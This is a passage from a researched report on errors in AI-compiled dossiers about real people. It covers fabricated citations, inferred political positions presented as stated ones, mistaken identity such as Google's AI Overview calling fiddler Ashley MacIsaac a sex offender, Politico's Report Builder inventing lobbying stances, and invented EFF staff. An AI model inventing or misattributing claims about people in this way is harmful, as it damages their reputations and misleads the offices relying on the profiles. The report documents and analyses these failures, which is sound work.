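| Rao and colleagues | Answers from ten AI systems | Links | 3% to 13% |

These results can't be ranked against each other, because a rate per citation is the chance that any one reference is false, while a rate per document is the chance that a paper contains at least one false reference. In İlter's data, the 13 fabrications made up 0.14% of the references but appeared in four of the 50 papers, or 8%. A reader who compared that 8% with another study's 0.4% would be comparing a rate per document with a rate per citation.

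Readers can't convert between the share of fabricated references and the share of papers that contain one unless they know how long the papers are and how the fabrications cluster. İlter's papers had about 180 checkable references each, and 0.144% of those references were fabricated. If the fabrications had been scattered at random, about 1 − (1 − 0.00144)^180, or 23%, of the papers would have contained at least one. Only 8% did, because two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications.

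A longer report can contain more hallucinated links even when a smaller share of its links are hallucinated. In tests by Rao and colleagues, OpenAI's research agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1, an ordinary model with search. But the agent gave about 41 links per question and GPT-4.1 gave about three, so the agent's reports averaged 1.4 hallucinated links each and GPT-4.1's answers about 0.2. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, of which about 15 were hallucinated. The percentage is useful for deciding whether to trust one link, but somebody deciding whether to circulate a whole dossier needs the count per document.

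Estimates of fabricated references can differ widely even when the units match. Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. They checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate was roughly 1.4 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive, a few months earlier, was 27 per 10,000 references, nearly twenty times higher. The most likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which invented references often lack. The lower figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

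Bove reports that by May 2026 the legal analyst Damien Charlotin had catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material, and that new cases were arriving at about five a day, up from two or three a month a year earlier. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over that period, so we can't calculate what share contained errors. The catalogue also includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, and some of its growth must come from judges and opposing lawyers getting better at finding them.

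Older experiments found much higher rates. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they generated. Those percentages cover only references that a model wrote on request, whereas an audit of published papers also counts references that people found themselves, and is done after authors and editors have removed some of the bad ones. An unchecked dossier is closer to the experiments, though many of the models they tested are now obsolete. On 28 November 2026 Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That may be right for the best new systems, but the false references already in print would remain, and retrieval will go on finding them.

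### Policy reports that credited real people

Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government reports than in science, because no index covers the claims in policy memos the way databases cover journal articles. They offer no figure, and the evidence consists of cases somebody happened to catch.

The best-known case of invented publications is the report of the Make America Healthy Again commission, which the White House released in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's more than 500 cited sources did not exist, which the White House blamed on formatting. The report listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia, as first author of one of them, a paper on adolescents' mental health during the pandemic. She told NOTUS that she had worked on the subject but that neither she nor her colleagues had written that paper. Harold Farber, a paediatrician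 at Baylor College of Medicine, said that a paper credited to him did not exist either, and that he had never worked with its other supposed authors.

Deloitte's 2025 report for Australia's employment department, about a computer system that penalises welfare recipients, credited Lisa Burton Crawford with a book she had not written. Crawford is a professor of public law at the University of Sydney. Her colleague Christopher Rudge noticed the error because he had never heard of the book and its title lay outside her field. Crawford called the false attribution concerning and asked Deloitte to explain how the citations had come about. The report, which dealt with legal compliance, also included an invented quote from a federal judge's ruling. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version with 127 references instead of 141. Compilers of dossiers often lack Rudge's knowledge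 of a person's work, and without it they would have no reason to doubt such a book.

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. In South Africa's draft national policy on AI, at least 6 of the 67 sources were fictitious, and the government withdrew the draft. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had a related problem with links that led nowhere. According to press reports, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of its publications were faulty.

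Consultancies have kept making the same mistake since the Deloitte affair. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, reports that a KPMG publication was full of hallucinations and relays a warning from GPTZero that false citations are increasing. A report from EY Canada has drawn similar criticism. These publications matter to anyone compiling dossiers because they rank well in searches and look authoritative. A system that retrieved the original Deloitte report while profiling Crawford would have found a book she never wrote cited in a document prepared for a government.

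Rates computed from these cases, such as 9% for South Africa and a little over 1% for the American report, can't be generalized to ordinary policy papers, because these documents made the news for being bad. Ordinary papers might be much cleaner, or might never have had a reader who checked.

### When somebody tells the scholar

Most people credited with a publication they didn't write probably never hear about it. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, found out on 31 March 2026, when the editor in chief of Disability Studies Quarterly wrote to tell her that an article in the journal had falsely cited her and five other scholars. The editor apologised and said that the journal was retracting the article.

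In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Richardson praises the editor for contacting every scholar the citations could have harmed, and for doing it "in an exceptionally thoughtful and caring manner". She also suspects that most hallucinated citations never come to light, let alone lead to a retraction. An audit by Topaz's team supports her suspicion. Topaz told 林 that, at the time of the audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references.

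Even people well placed to complain aren't guaranteed a correction. In November 2025 an article in DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences, a Springer Nature title, credited one of Retraction Watch's two cofounders with a Nature article that doesn't exist. One of the paper's authors answered a request for comment with one word, "Unsubscribe", according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found the false credit still in place twelve months on. Few policy analysts have as much leverage as the cofounder of a publication devoted to exposing bad papers.

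### From reference lists to dossiers

The audits apply to dossiers less directly than their titles suggest, because they cover requests for papers on a subject, where the model supplies the authors' names. Someone compiling a dossier gives the model a name and asks for that person's papers.

Zhao and colleagues used arXiv papers to study whose names appear in the first situation. Authors in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any actual researcher. Those who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Models seem to favor famous researchers when they make up references, so well-known scholars are likely to have the most false papers in other people's reference lists, where a retrieval system can pick them up. For a little-known person,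 the greater danger is probably that a model will invent publications to fill a list when it has very little information, but none of these audits measured that.

They also give little information about real works credited to the wrong person, which may be the more common error in a dossier. Topaz's team and Zhao's both judged a reference by whether its title existed, so a real report with Farrowby's name wrongly attached would have passed. İlter compared authors, but only for references that had already failed an earlier check. The automatic comparison flagged two of the nine chimeric references, and a person reading the entries found the other seven.

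Another gap is that policy writing, such as think-tank reports, testimony and newspaper columns, mostly lacks the identifiers that journals use. Topaz and colleagues excluded 23% of all references because they had no PubMed identifier, mainly websites, books and reports, and Zhao and colleagues filtered out references that looked non-academic. Of the 138 references that automatic searches could not find at all in İlter's study, only seven were fabricated, while 57 were items such as blog posts, technical reports and theses. These results suggest that a compiler who ran the same tools on an analyst's publications and deleted every title they failed to find would remove real work and make her look less qualified than she is.

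Finding a title in a search is also weak evidence that the publication exists. Zhao and colleagues report that Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, has a growing number of entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have counted a false reference as genuine if enough authors had copied it. A compiler who searches Google Scholar for Farrowby could find *Border Taxes and the Steel Trade* under her name with three citations and no text to open.

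Zhao and colleagues believe that real references cited for claims they don't support are more common than nonexistent references, and that nobody can yet detect these mismatches reliably. A dossier can therefore list only genuine publications and still misstate what the subject argued in them.

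## Positions the person does not hold

A position is a stance that a person has taken on a particular question at a particular time. The claim "In March 2024 Farrowby opposed public subsidies for new nuclear plants unless the state took a share of the profits" can be checked against the transcript because it gives the question, her answer, her condition and the date, whereas "Farrowby is sceptical of nuclear power" is too vague to check. Offices use the positions listed in a dossier to decide whom to invite, lobby or leave out.

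### What counts as evidence

| Evidence | What it shows about the subject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | She expressed this view on this date | Whether she was speaking for herself or for an employer |
| A vote | She backed or opposed one text | Why she did, since legislators sometimes vote for a bill they dislike to get one clause |
| A signature | She put her name to a letter | Whether she agrees with every sentence in it |
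| A paper's argument | She defended its conclusion | What she thinks of policies the paper discusses without judging |
| An employer's policy | Her employer holds this view | Whether she does |

A reported position is one the subject has personally expressed, in words, a vote, a signature or an argument. An inferred position is somebody's guess at what she thinks, and an employer's policy can only support an inference. Both can belong in a dossier. For example, it is true and useful to write that Farrowby's employer, Northmere, campaigns against nuclear subsidies and that Farrowby has not commented. A model that shortens this to "Farrowby opposes nuclear subsidies" presents an inference as a reported position.

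Even if she does privately oppose them, the shortened sentence is still a misattribution, because readers of a dossier will take it to mean that she has said so somewhere, and she hasn't. A committee member may ask her to defend a stance that she never took in public and perhaps had good reason to keep to herself. Political opinions are also a specially protected kind of personal data in the European Union. A correct guess does less harm than a wrong one, but the compiler can't tell which it has made without evidence from Farrowby, which would make guessing unnecessary.

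Guesses accumulate easily when a form has a field for every issue. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini infer where 15 UK parties stood on every policy question in a test set, using the most relevant paragraphs of their 2024 manifestos. They described the results as inferences, but a manifesto is unlikely to address every question, and anyone who copied such a table into a dossier could easily leave out that the positions were inferred.

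Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked three models where parties stood on issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, normally supplying a passage that explained the party's stance. When they removed the passage, GPT-5.4 declined to answer throughout the German test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash almost always noted that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory. Those answers matched the party's real stance 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

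A 93% success rate makes guessing more tempting. A compiler who checks five of Claude's guesses will probably find all five correct and stop checking, and the wrong guesses look the same as the right ones. The 93% rate was also for well-known parties, in elections close to the end of the models' training data. Guesses about an analyst with a dozen publications are probably a good deal less accurate.

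### Guessing from party, employer or field

A model that has read little about a person can still predict what people like her tend to think. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested such predictions on 27,770 votes that 710 members of the European Parliament cast on 47 important proposals in 2024. The most successful prompt gave each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, and included anonymised speeches from the debate.

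The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure that combines precision and recall across the three possible votes (for, against and abstain). Always answering "for" would have scored 0.666, because 77% of the votes were in favour. National party was the strongest predictor. For centre-left and liberal groups, the model usually got the group's line right, so most of its mistakes were on members who broke with that line. It almost never predicted an abstention, and it did worst on far-left and far-right groups. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. These errors are a problem for policy work because an office that commissions a dossier on a legislator can look up the party line itself and wants to know where she departs from it.

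Guesses based on demographics are less reliable for individuals than for groups. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which reconstructs voting patterns from traits such as age and education, cites benchmarks in which models simulating surveys were right about individuals only 30% to 40% of the time. The method can still produce accurate totals because mistakes about different people partly cancel out, but that can't happen in a dossier on one person.

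### Questions that assume an answer

If a model is asked "Why does Farrowby oppose nuclear power?" and accepts the premise that she does, it will supply her reasons. Chatbots often accepted the premises of the altered questions in Suzgun and colleagues' tests.

Models resist famous falsehoods much better than false claims about a little-known person's views. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with leading questions based on recurring false or misleading claims about US elections, on subjects such as noncitizen voting and voting machines. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark hedged in 22% of its answers and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18%. The likely reason is that journalists and officials have debunked these claims many times, so models encounter the corrections in training and search, whereas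 nobody has published a page explaining that Odile Farrowby does not oppose nuclear power.

### Politico's Report Builder

The fullest public record of invented positions concerns organisations. Politico, a news company that covers government, offered a tool called Report Builder to subscribers of Politico Pro, its service for policy professionals. The tool answered subscribers' questions with reports drawn from Politico's journalism. In 2025 a member of staff asked it what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about.

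According to *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025), the tool said that the basket weavers were lobbying on data privacy, were worried about a proposal in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and wanted stronger consumer rights. It also said that the plumbers supported Senator Ted Cruz's No Tax on Tips Act because plumbers often receive tips, but were aware that it might reduce federal revenue.

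Much of this report would survive fact-checking, since the bill is real and the account of it is reasonable. But the tool invented the connection between the bill and the groups in the question, including a motive and a reservation for the plumbers. The paragraph on the basket weavers also had a citation. Looking up the Guild would expose the error at once, but the same sentences about a real trade association would pass for ordinary lobbying intelligence, and only checking whether the sources support them would reveal the problem.

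Staff taped printouts of the tool's mistakes to a wall in Politico's office. Their union, the PEN Guild, had already filed grievances in August 2024 over Report Builder and Live Summaries. Live Summaries produced unedited coverage of that year's Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate, and the union alleged that one summary misattributed political actions, according to Talking Biz News. The journalists' contract required Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their jobs. It also required human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering.

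Management argued that Report Builder was not journalism. The company told Tani that subscribers had asked for customisable summaries and that the tool was still a work in progress. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified at an arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025), which relays Nieman Lab's account of the transcript, reports that Schatz was shown some of the tool's output and agreed that he wouldn't publish it, since the information "does not reflect reality". He argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes him as saying, "I would not publish this as an article because it's not an article."

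That may be a fair description of how the company was organised, but it would mean little to a lobbyist who had paid for a report that carried Politico's name and cited its reporters.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's terms on notice, bargaining and human oversight. Report Builder had issued 500-word reports that contained "glaring errors" and had not been reviewed by an editor. Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes the arbitrator's description of some of the material as "erroneous and even absurd". Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief said in a statement that they respected the decision and would keep adopting new technology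 (reproduced in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

In May 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. By November 2026 it was testing a way to make its energy reporting available inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*, so other companies' models will now use that reporting to answer subscribers' questions.

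The case doesn't give an error rate, because staff wrote the question about the basket weavers to make the tool fail. Because the case was a labour dispute, the arbitrator decided only what Politico owed its journalists, not what it owed any person or group whose views the tool got wrong.

### Old views and other people's arguments

Report Builder also presented outdated information as current. Tani reports that an early version described Republican lawmakers in Indiana as preparing for "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", long after the Supreme Court had overturned that abortion ruling in 2022. Politico itself had broken the news, and its product team later corrected the error.

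A dossier can present a view the person has since abandoned as her current one. A model's training text ends on some date, and most of the pages about a person usually come from the period when she was in the news. Web search does not always correct this. De la Fuente and colleagues asked ordinary questions about voting with search switched on, and 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers still relied on past election cycles.

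A model's description of a politician can also change when the politician hasn't. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits chatbots associated with the 2024 candidates shifted over time and that the answers were sensitive to steering. Some of that shift presumably followed the news, but if two dossiers on Farrowby from different months disagree, the model may be the reason.

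A model can also mistake a person's summary of an argument for support of it. Suppose Farrowby's best-known paper sets out the case for nuclear subsidies over four pages and then rejects it. A system that retrieves short passages about "Farrowby" and "nuclear subsidies" may well return text from those pages without the rejection.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. They gave the tools between 10 and 300 documents on the US dispute over TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 answers contained a hallucination. Few of the hallucinations involved invented names or numbers. More often, the tools overinterpreted the documents or dropped the attribution, so that one senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers.

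Dropping an attribution does more damage in a dossier. Without "supporters of subsidies argue that", Farrowby's is the only name left on the page, and the argument appears to be hers. The 30% is only a rough guide because the study was small and one person coded all the answers. Peters and colleagues saw similar overreading in their larger test. When they rewrote the evidence to be vague, the answers avoided adding unsupported claims only 76% of the time.

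### How accurately models state positions

The tests so far cover parties and legislators. There appears to be no comparable test for think-tank analysts, academics or other named experts, whose views are harder to find.

Models' accuracy on party positions depends heavily on whether they are given the relevant text. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, checked models against 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties. The best model, DeepSeek R1, got 67.1% right, and GPT-4o got 62.4%, though both are now old. Peters and colleagues cite earlier evaluations, including some of systems with retrieval, in which answers deviated from official positions 25% to 54% of the time. In their own test, which supplied one clear passage per question, models scored 97% on a combined measure of faithfulness, impartiality and suitable confidence, as judged by a panel of other models.

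*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models on how much emphasis eight Japanese and South Korean parties put on various issues in their manifestos. Trained coders had already measured this emphasis. When asked which of a country's four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the best fixed guess. When asked to place a single party on a four-step scale, they were right only 22.4% of the time, while answering "not a stated priority" to every question would have scored 37.9%. Accuracy on the same scale rose to 95.6% when the prompt included the coders' answers, so the models could use the scale but lacked the facts.

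A dossier covers one person and usually has to say how strongly she holds a view, which is the kind of question that language models answered badly. Comparisons between people may be more reliable, but they can still produce positions that nobody has taken. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Atlanta who asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT might rank the candidates sensibly even if none of them had ever used the word. Attia and Chudziak's data also measure how much a party wrote about an issue, not which side it took. Similarly, writing six papers on nuclear subsidies shows that the subject interests Farrowby, but not whether she supports the subsidies.

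The 2026 US midterms prompted many audits of chatbots, partly because voters now use them to learn about candidates and elections. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a February poll in which 39% of US voters said they were likely to do so. Most of the questions in these audits concerned voting procedure, as in de la Fuente and colleagues' test, so the audits provide little evidence about how chatbots describe candidates' views. States United's *AI and Elections* found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in early 2026, down from error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% a few months earlier. But 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete, and it relied heavily on Wikipedia for them.

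A study by the company Forum AI found far more errors. Nearly 36% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle with News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Different questions probably account for much of the gap, since States United asked about things like registration and election dates, which can be checked on an official website. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

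The compiler's settings can affect which sources a dossier uses. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the midterms from fixed search results. Only a stored note about the user varied, like those chatbots save from earlier conversations. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points, and a note that the user was a Republican shifted citations politically to the right. Two researchers asking the same question about a senator could therefore get her positions from different outlets.

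### Hard cases

If Farrowby has changed her mind about nuclear subsidies, the dossier needs both views and any reason she gave for the change. Models handle conflicting records badly. When Peters and colleagues added a passage that contradicted the party's stance, the combined score fell from 97% to 80%, the lowest of any condition. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often followed whichever passage came first, though they did not show this preference in the Dutch test. A model that did the same with search results could attribute to Farrowby whichever view appeared in the top one.

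If a person backed nuclear subsidies in 2012 and has said nothing about them since, an accurate entry would be "Supported nuclear subsidies in 2012; no later statement found." This lets readers see that the person's view may have changed. "Supports nuclear subsidies" would go well beyond the evidence.

People who sign a joint letter may not agree with all of it. Suppose Farrowby and 40 other economists sign a letter calling for a carbon border tax within two years, and she remarks on a podcast the same week that the timetable is unrealistic. Her signature is good evidence that she wants the tax but poor evidence that she wants it within two years, and she rejected that timetable on the podcast. An accurate entry would include her signature, the letter's main demand, and her disagreement with the deadline. A model is likely to miss her reservation, because the letter is on many websites with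 her name attached and the podcast may have no transcript. Even without the podcast, the dossier shouldn't list each sentence of the letter as a separate position of hers.

Former officials are perhaps the hardest cases. Suppose that Farrowby was the energy ministry's spokeswoman from 2015 to 2018 and defended nuclear subsidies dozens of times. Those quotes are genuine, and a search will find more of them than of anything she has said since. But they state the government's position, so the dossier can say only that she "defended the subsidies as the ministry's spokeswoman". How much such statements reveal about an official's own views depends on the job. A minister can resign over a policy, so staying in office is some evidence of agreement, whereas a career civil servant is expected to defend whatever the government decides. After she leaves, a reader can also make the opposite mistake and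 take her newspaper column as a hint of what the ministry is planning.

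## Mistaken identity, false connections and wrong contact details

Every claim in a dossier depends on matching a record to the right person. If the match is wrong, a dossier on the economist Odile Farrowby may include a dentist's opinions, funding from a company that has never paid her, or a stranger's phone number. These errors are hard to spot because the record itself is often genuine.

### Deciding which pages concern the same person

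Long before language models, publishers and librarians had to work out which papers belonged to which author, a task they call author name disambiguation. Different people can share a name, and one person can appear under several names because of abbreviations, pen names or translation errors. A system that matches records incorrectly can therefore combine two people into one or leave out part of a person's career.

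*LEAD* (2025), which presents one such system, describes the usual first step. A program puts all authors with the same last name and first initial into one block and compares records only within that block, which saves a great deal of computing. Odile Farrowby the economist shares a block with the dentist and with Oscar Farrowby, a hydrologist. If the economist published under another surname before she married, those papers are in a different block, and the program never compares them with her later ones.

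Within a block, programs look at clues such as co-authors, employers and subjects. *LEAD* uses a language model to turn text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and then links records in a graph. This should easily separate an economist from a dentist, but it probably helps much less in telling two economists apart.

A language model can also make the decision directly. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) prints the prompts for this. The model writes a one-sentence description of a person or thing from a single fact. It then compares that description with those of a short list of candidates and must return the letter of the identical one or of "None of above". Suppose the single fact is that Odile Farrowby spoke at a council meeting about a new electricity substation. That fits the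 energy economist and the dentist on the town council about equally well, but the prompt has no option for "impossible to tell". A project that builds a huge knowledge base needs such shortcuts, while whoever compiles a dossier on one person can set a page aside when the match is unclear.

Published tests of this skill can make it look easier than it is in practice. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests whether models can match the names of people from the Mongol world across sources in several languages and scripts. Half of its 396 pairs of names are matches, and the rest include identical names that belong to different people. An even split is a sensible way to compare models, but in a real search, pages about other people can far outnumber pages about the subject. Suppose a search returns 25 pages about Farrowby and 220 about her namesakes, and a system judges 95% of each group correctly.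 It will keep about 24 of the right pages and 11 of the wrong ones, so nearly a third of the pages it keeps will be about somebody else.

Names from other scripts are harder to match to the right person. A Chinese name in Latin letters loses its characters and usually its tones, so names that look quite different in Chinese can become identical in English. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) lists earlier name disambiguation methods. Only three of the first eleven, which date from 1998 to 2017, supported Chinese names.

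Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Futurism, a technology news site, gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 private individuals and asked for their addresses. In about a dozen cases, Grok returned details of someone else. Often it listed people with similar names and asked for more information, which lets the user see the ambiguity. A system that has to produce one finished profile would be more likely to pick a name from the list. Software does not reliably catch the mistake afterwards, as the test of Xu and colleagues' detector showed.

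Research systems search in rounds, so one wrong decision can distort every later round. If the system accepts the dentist's council page in the first round, its running summary will include the dentist's town, the next queries will include the town too, and most of the new results will be about the dentist. If the system also sorts pages by such details, as Zhu and colleagues' system did to tell the ambassador from the physicist, it will start to discard the economist's pages.

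Counting sources doesn't help detect mistaken identity, because five pages about the same wrong person can all agree. An average error rate doesn't help much either. If one dossier in twenty is half about somebody else and the other nineteen are perfect, only 2.5% of all claims are wrong (assuming the dossiers are equally long), even though half the claims in that one dossier are.

### Ashley MacIsaac and Google's AI Overview

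In December 2025, Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia, was arranging a concert at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax. The First Nation's leaders cancelled it after reading that he was a sex offender. The false claim came from an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google often places above its search results. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the summary falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and as listed on the national sex offender registry.

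Google's system had mixed MacIsaac's biography with that of a man who has the same last name and appears to live in Newfoundland and Labrador, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac's only publicly recorded trouble with the law was for cannabis possession more than two decades ago, for which he received a discharge.

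The First Nation had done roughly what a policy office does when it looks up a speaker before an event. In its apology, which appears in Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, it blamed "an AI-assisted search". The press reports mention only a matching last name, so anyone who had opened the articles behind the summary would probably have noticed they were about a different man.

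MacIsaac found out about the summary because the organisers confronted him. He told The Globe and Mail that he might have lost other work without knowing it, if promoters had read the summary and decided not to book him. Most subjects of a dossier would not learn of such a loss either, since an office that drops somebody from a list of speakers rarely explains why.

Google corrected the errors piecemeal. After MacIsaac complained on social media, a search for his name alone stopped producing an AI biography. A search for his name plus a town connected to the other man still returned "convicted of sexual assault" until that summary disappeared too. National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that by May 2026, AI Overviews about MacIsaac mentioned the earlier errors, and a search for the other man's offences produced a warning that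 they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The warning helps a person who reads all of it, but the corrections and news coverage also put MacIsaac's name beside those crimes on many more pages, and a system that retrieves short passages could pick up the association without the denial.

Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026 for $1.5 million. The suit ended on 29 July with a notice of discontinuance that gave no reason. Ridder (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that neither side answered questions about the suit and that no court tested its claims. Companies can suffer from conflation too, as the Minnesota solar installer Wolf River alleges in its suit against Google.

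### Overstated connections

A connection is easier to get wrong than a biography. It involves two names, either of which can lead to the wrong record, and a relation between them that the dossier can exaggerate. Suppose Farrowby and an executive of Tarnbeck Cells, the battery maker, once sat on the same conference panel. The event page lists both names, and a model asked about her links to industry may turn that into "has collaborated with Tarnbeck Cells". Or suppose an oil company's foundation gave Northmere, her employer, a grant for a transport programme. "Farrowby has received oil industry funding" would be false unless some of the money paid for her salary or her research. She may have joined Northmere after the grant ran out.

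Systems that store facts in a fixed form make such exaggeration more likely. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes a system that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. To stop the list of relations from growing without limit, a model decides whether each new relation means the same as one already on the list. It sees one example of the new relation and again has to choose a letter or "None of above". If a model treated "received travel expenses from" as a kind of "received funding from", a reimbursed train ticket would be recorded as funding. A triple also has no obvious place for the amount, the year or the programme, which a reader would need to judge whether the connection matters.

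No one appears to have published how often profiles of real people overstate connections. Judging this takes a lot of work because someone has to read the source and decide how strong a connection it supports. The public evidence is limited to connections that are entirely false.

### Invented staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has found news articles that quote EFF employees who do not exist. In June 2025 the Arabian Post, a news site, quoted "Linh Nguyen from the Electronic Frontier Foundation" on neighbourhood policing apps. EFF reported that nobody there remembered such a colleague and that it could find no one of that name working on digital privacy. The site removed the article after EFF complained.

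A year later, one site repeatedly quoted EFF experts who don't exist. *'News' Site Keeps Hallucinating EFF Staffers* (Richman, 2026) names five whom News-USA Today, which has no connection with the newspaper USA Today, quoted within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. EFF tried to contact the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site quoted an invented EFF executive director, Jared Cohen.

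Richman suspects AI but doesn't prove it, and acknowledges that people may have made up some of the names. There is stronger evidence of AI use at WinBuzzer, a technology site that published made-up quotes from two real EFF employees. Its editor admitted that he used AI tools for research and citations, and wrote that with EFF in particular, "for whatever reason non-existing quotes are manufactured".

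Invented staff can get into a dossier in two ways. A compiler who asks for a list of EFF's experts on police surveillance may get the invented name Caitlin Chin, with a working link to an article that quotes her. Somebody will then waste an afternoon trying to reach her, but the error is otherwise harmless. It is worse if the name also belongs to a real person. There must be many people called Sarah Chen, and some surely work on technology policy. A system profiling one of them could find an article that quotes an invented Sarah Chen at EFF, match the name and the field, and record that the real one works there. A legislator's office that distrusts EFF might then drop her from a list of witnesses.

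### Experts listed without their knowledge

The International Burke Institute, the Russia-linked operation that Brandt described, also claimed connections to real experts. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, reports that the institute's roster included at least three current and former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, denied being a partner, although the institute's site still described it as one in September 2026.

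ChatGPT's part in this was smaller than some summaries suggest. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used it mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the institute's site, most of which seem to have come from other people's work. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined that were attributed to experts there were copies.

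Some of the copies named the wrong author. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford University, wrote an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, and the institute credited it to a professor at Nottingham who specialises in South Asian politics. A reader who checked only whether the article suited the Nottingham professor's field would accept the mistake.

In the other example, Meghan Benton, Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan and Kate Hooper wrote an article on migration for the Migration Policy Institute, a think tank. The Burke Institute credited it to Kate Howell, whom it presented as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute. Howell is a professor of food chemistry in Australia, and her author page used a real photograph of her, identical to one on a 2017 speaker page. OpenAI interprets the false credits as an attempt to look legitimate while hiding where the articles came from.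 The similar names suggest that this false credit may have begun with a botched search for Hooper's photograph, though nobody has shown that.

A system compiling a dossier on Howell could accept the whole author page, which shows her real name and photograph beside a real article. It might then add a false employer, a false publication and a false connection to the Burke Institute. An existence check would pass because the article is genuine, and a support check limited to the author page would pass because the page credits her. To catch the error, the system would have to compare the page with her university profile and notice that the two describe different careers.

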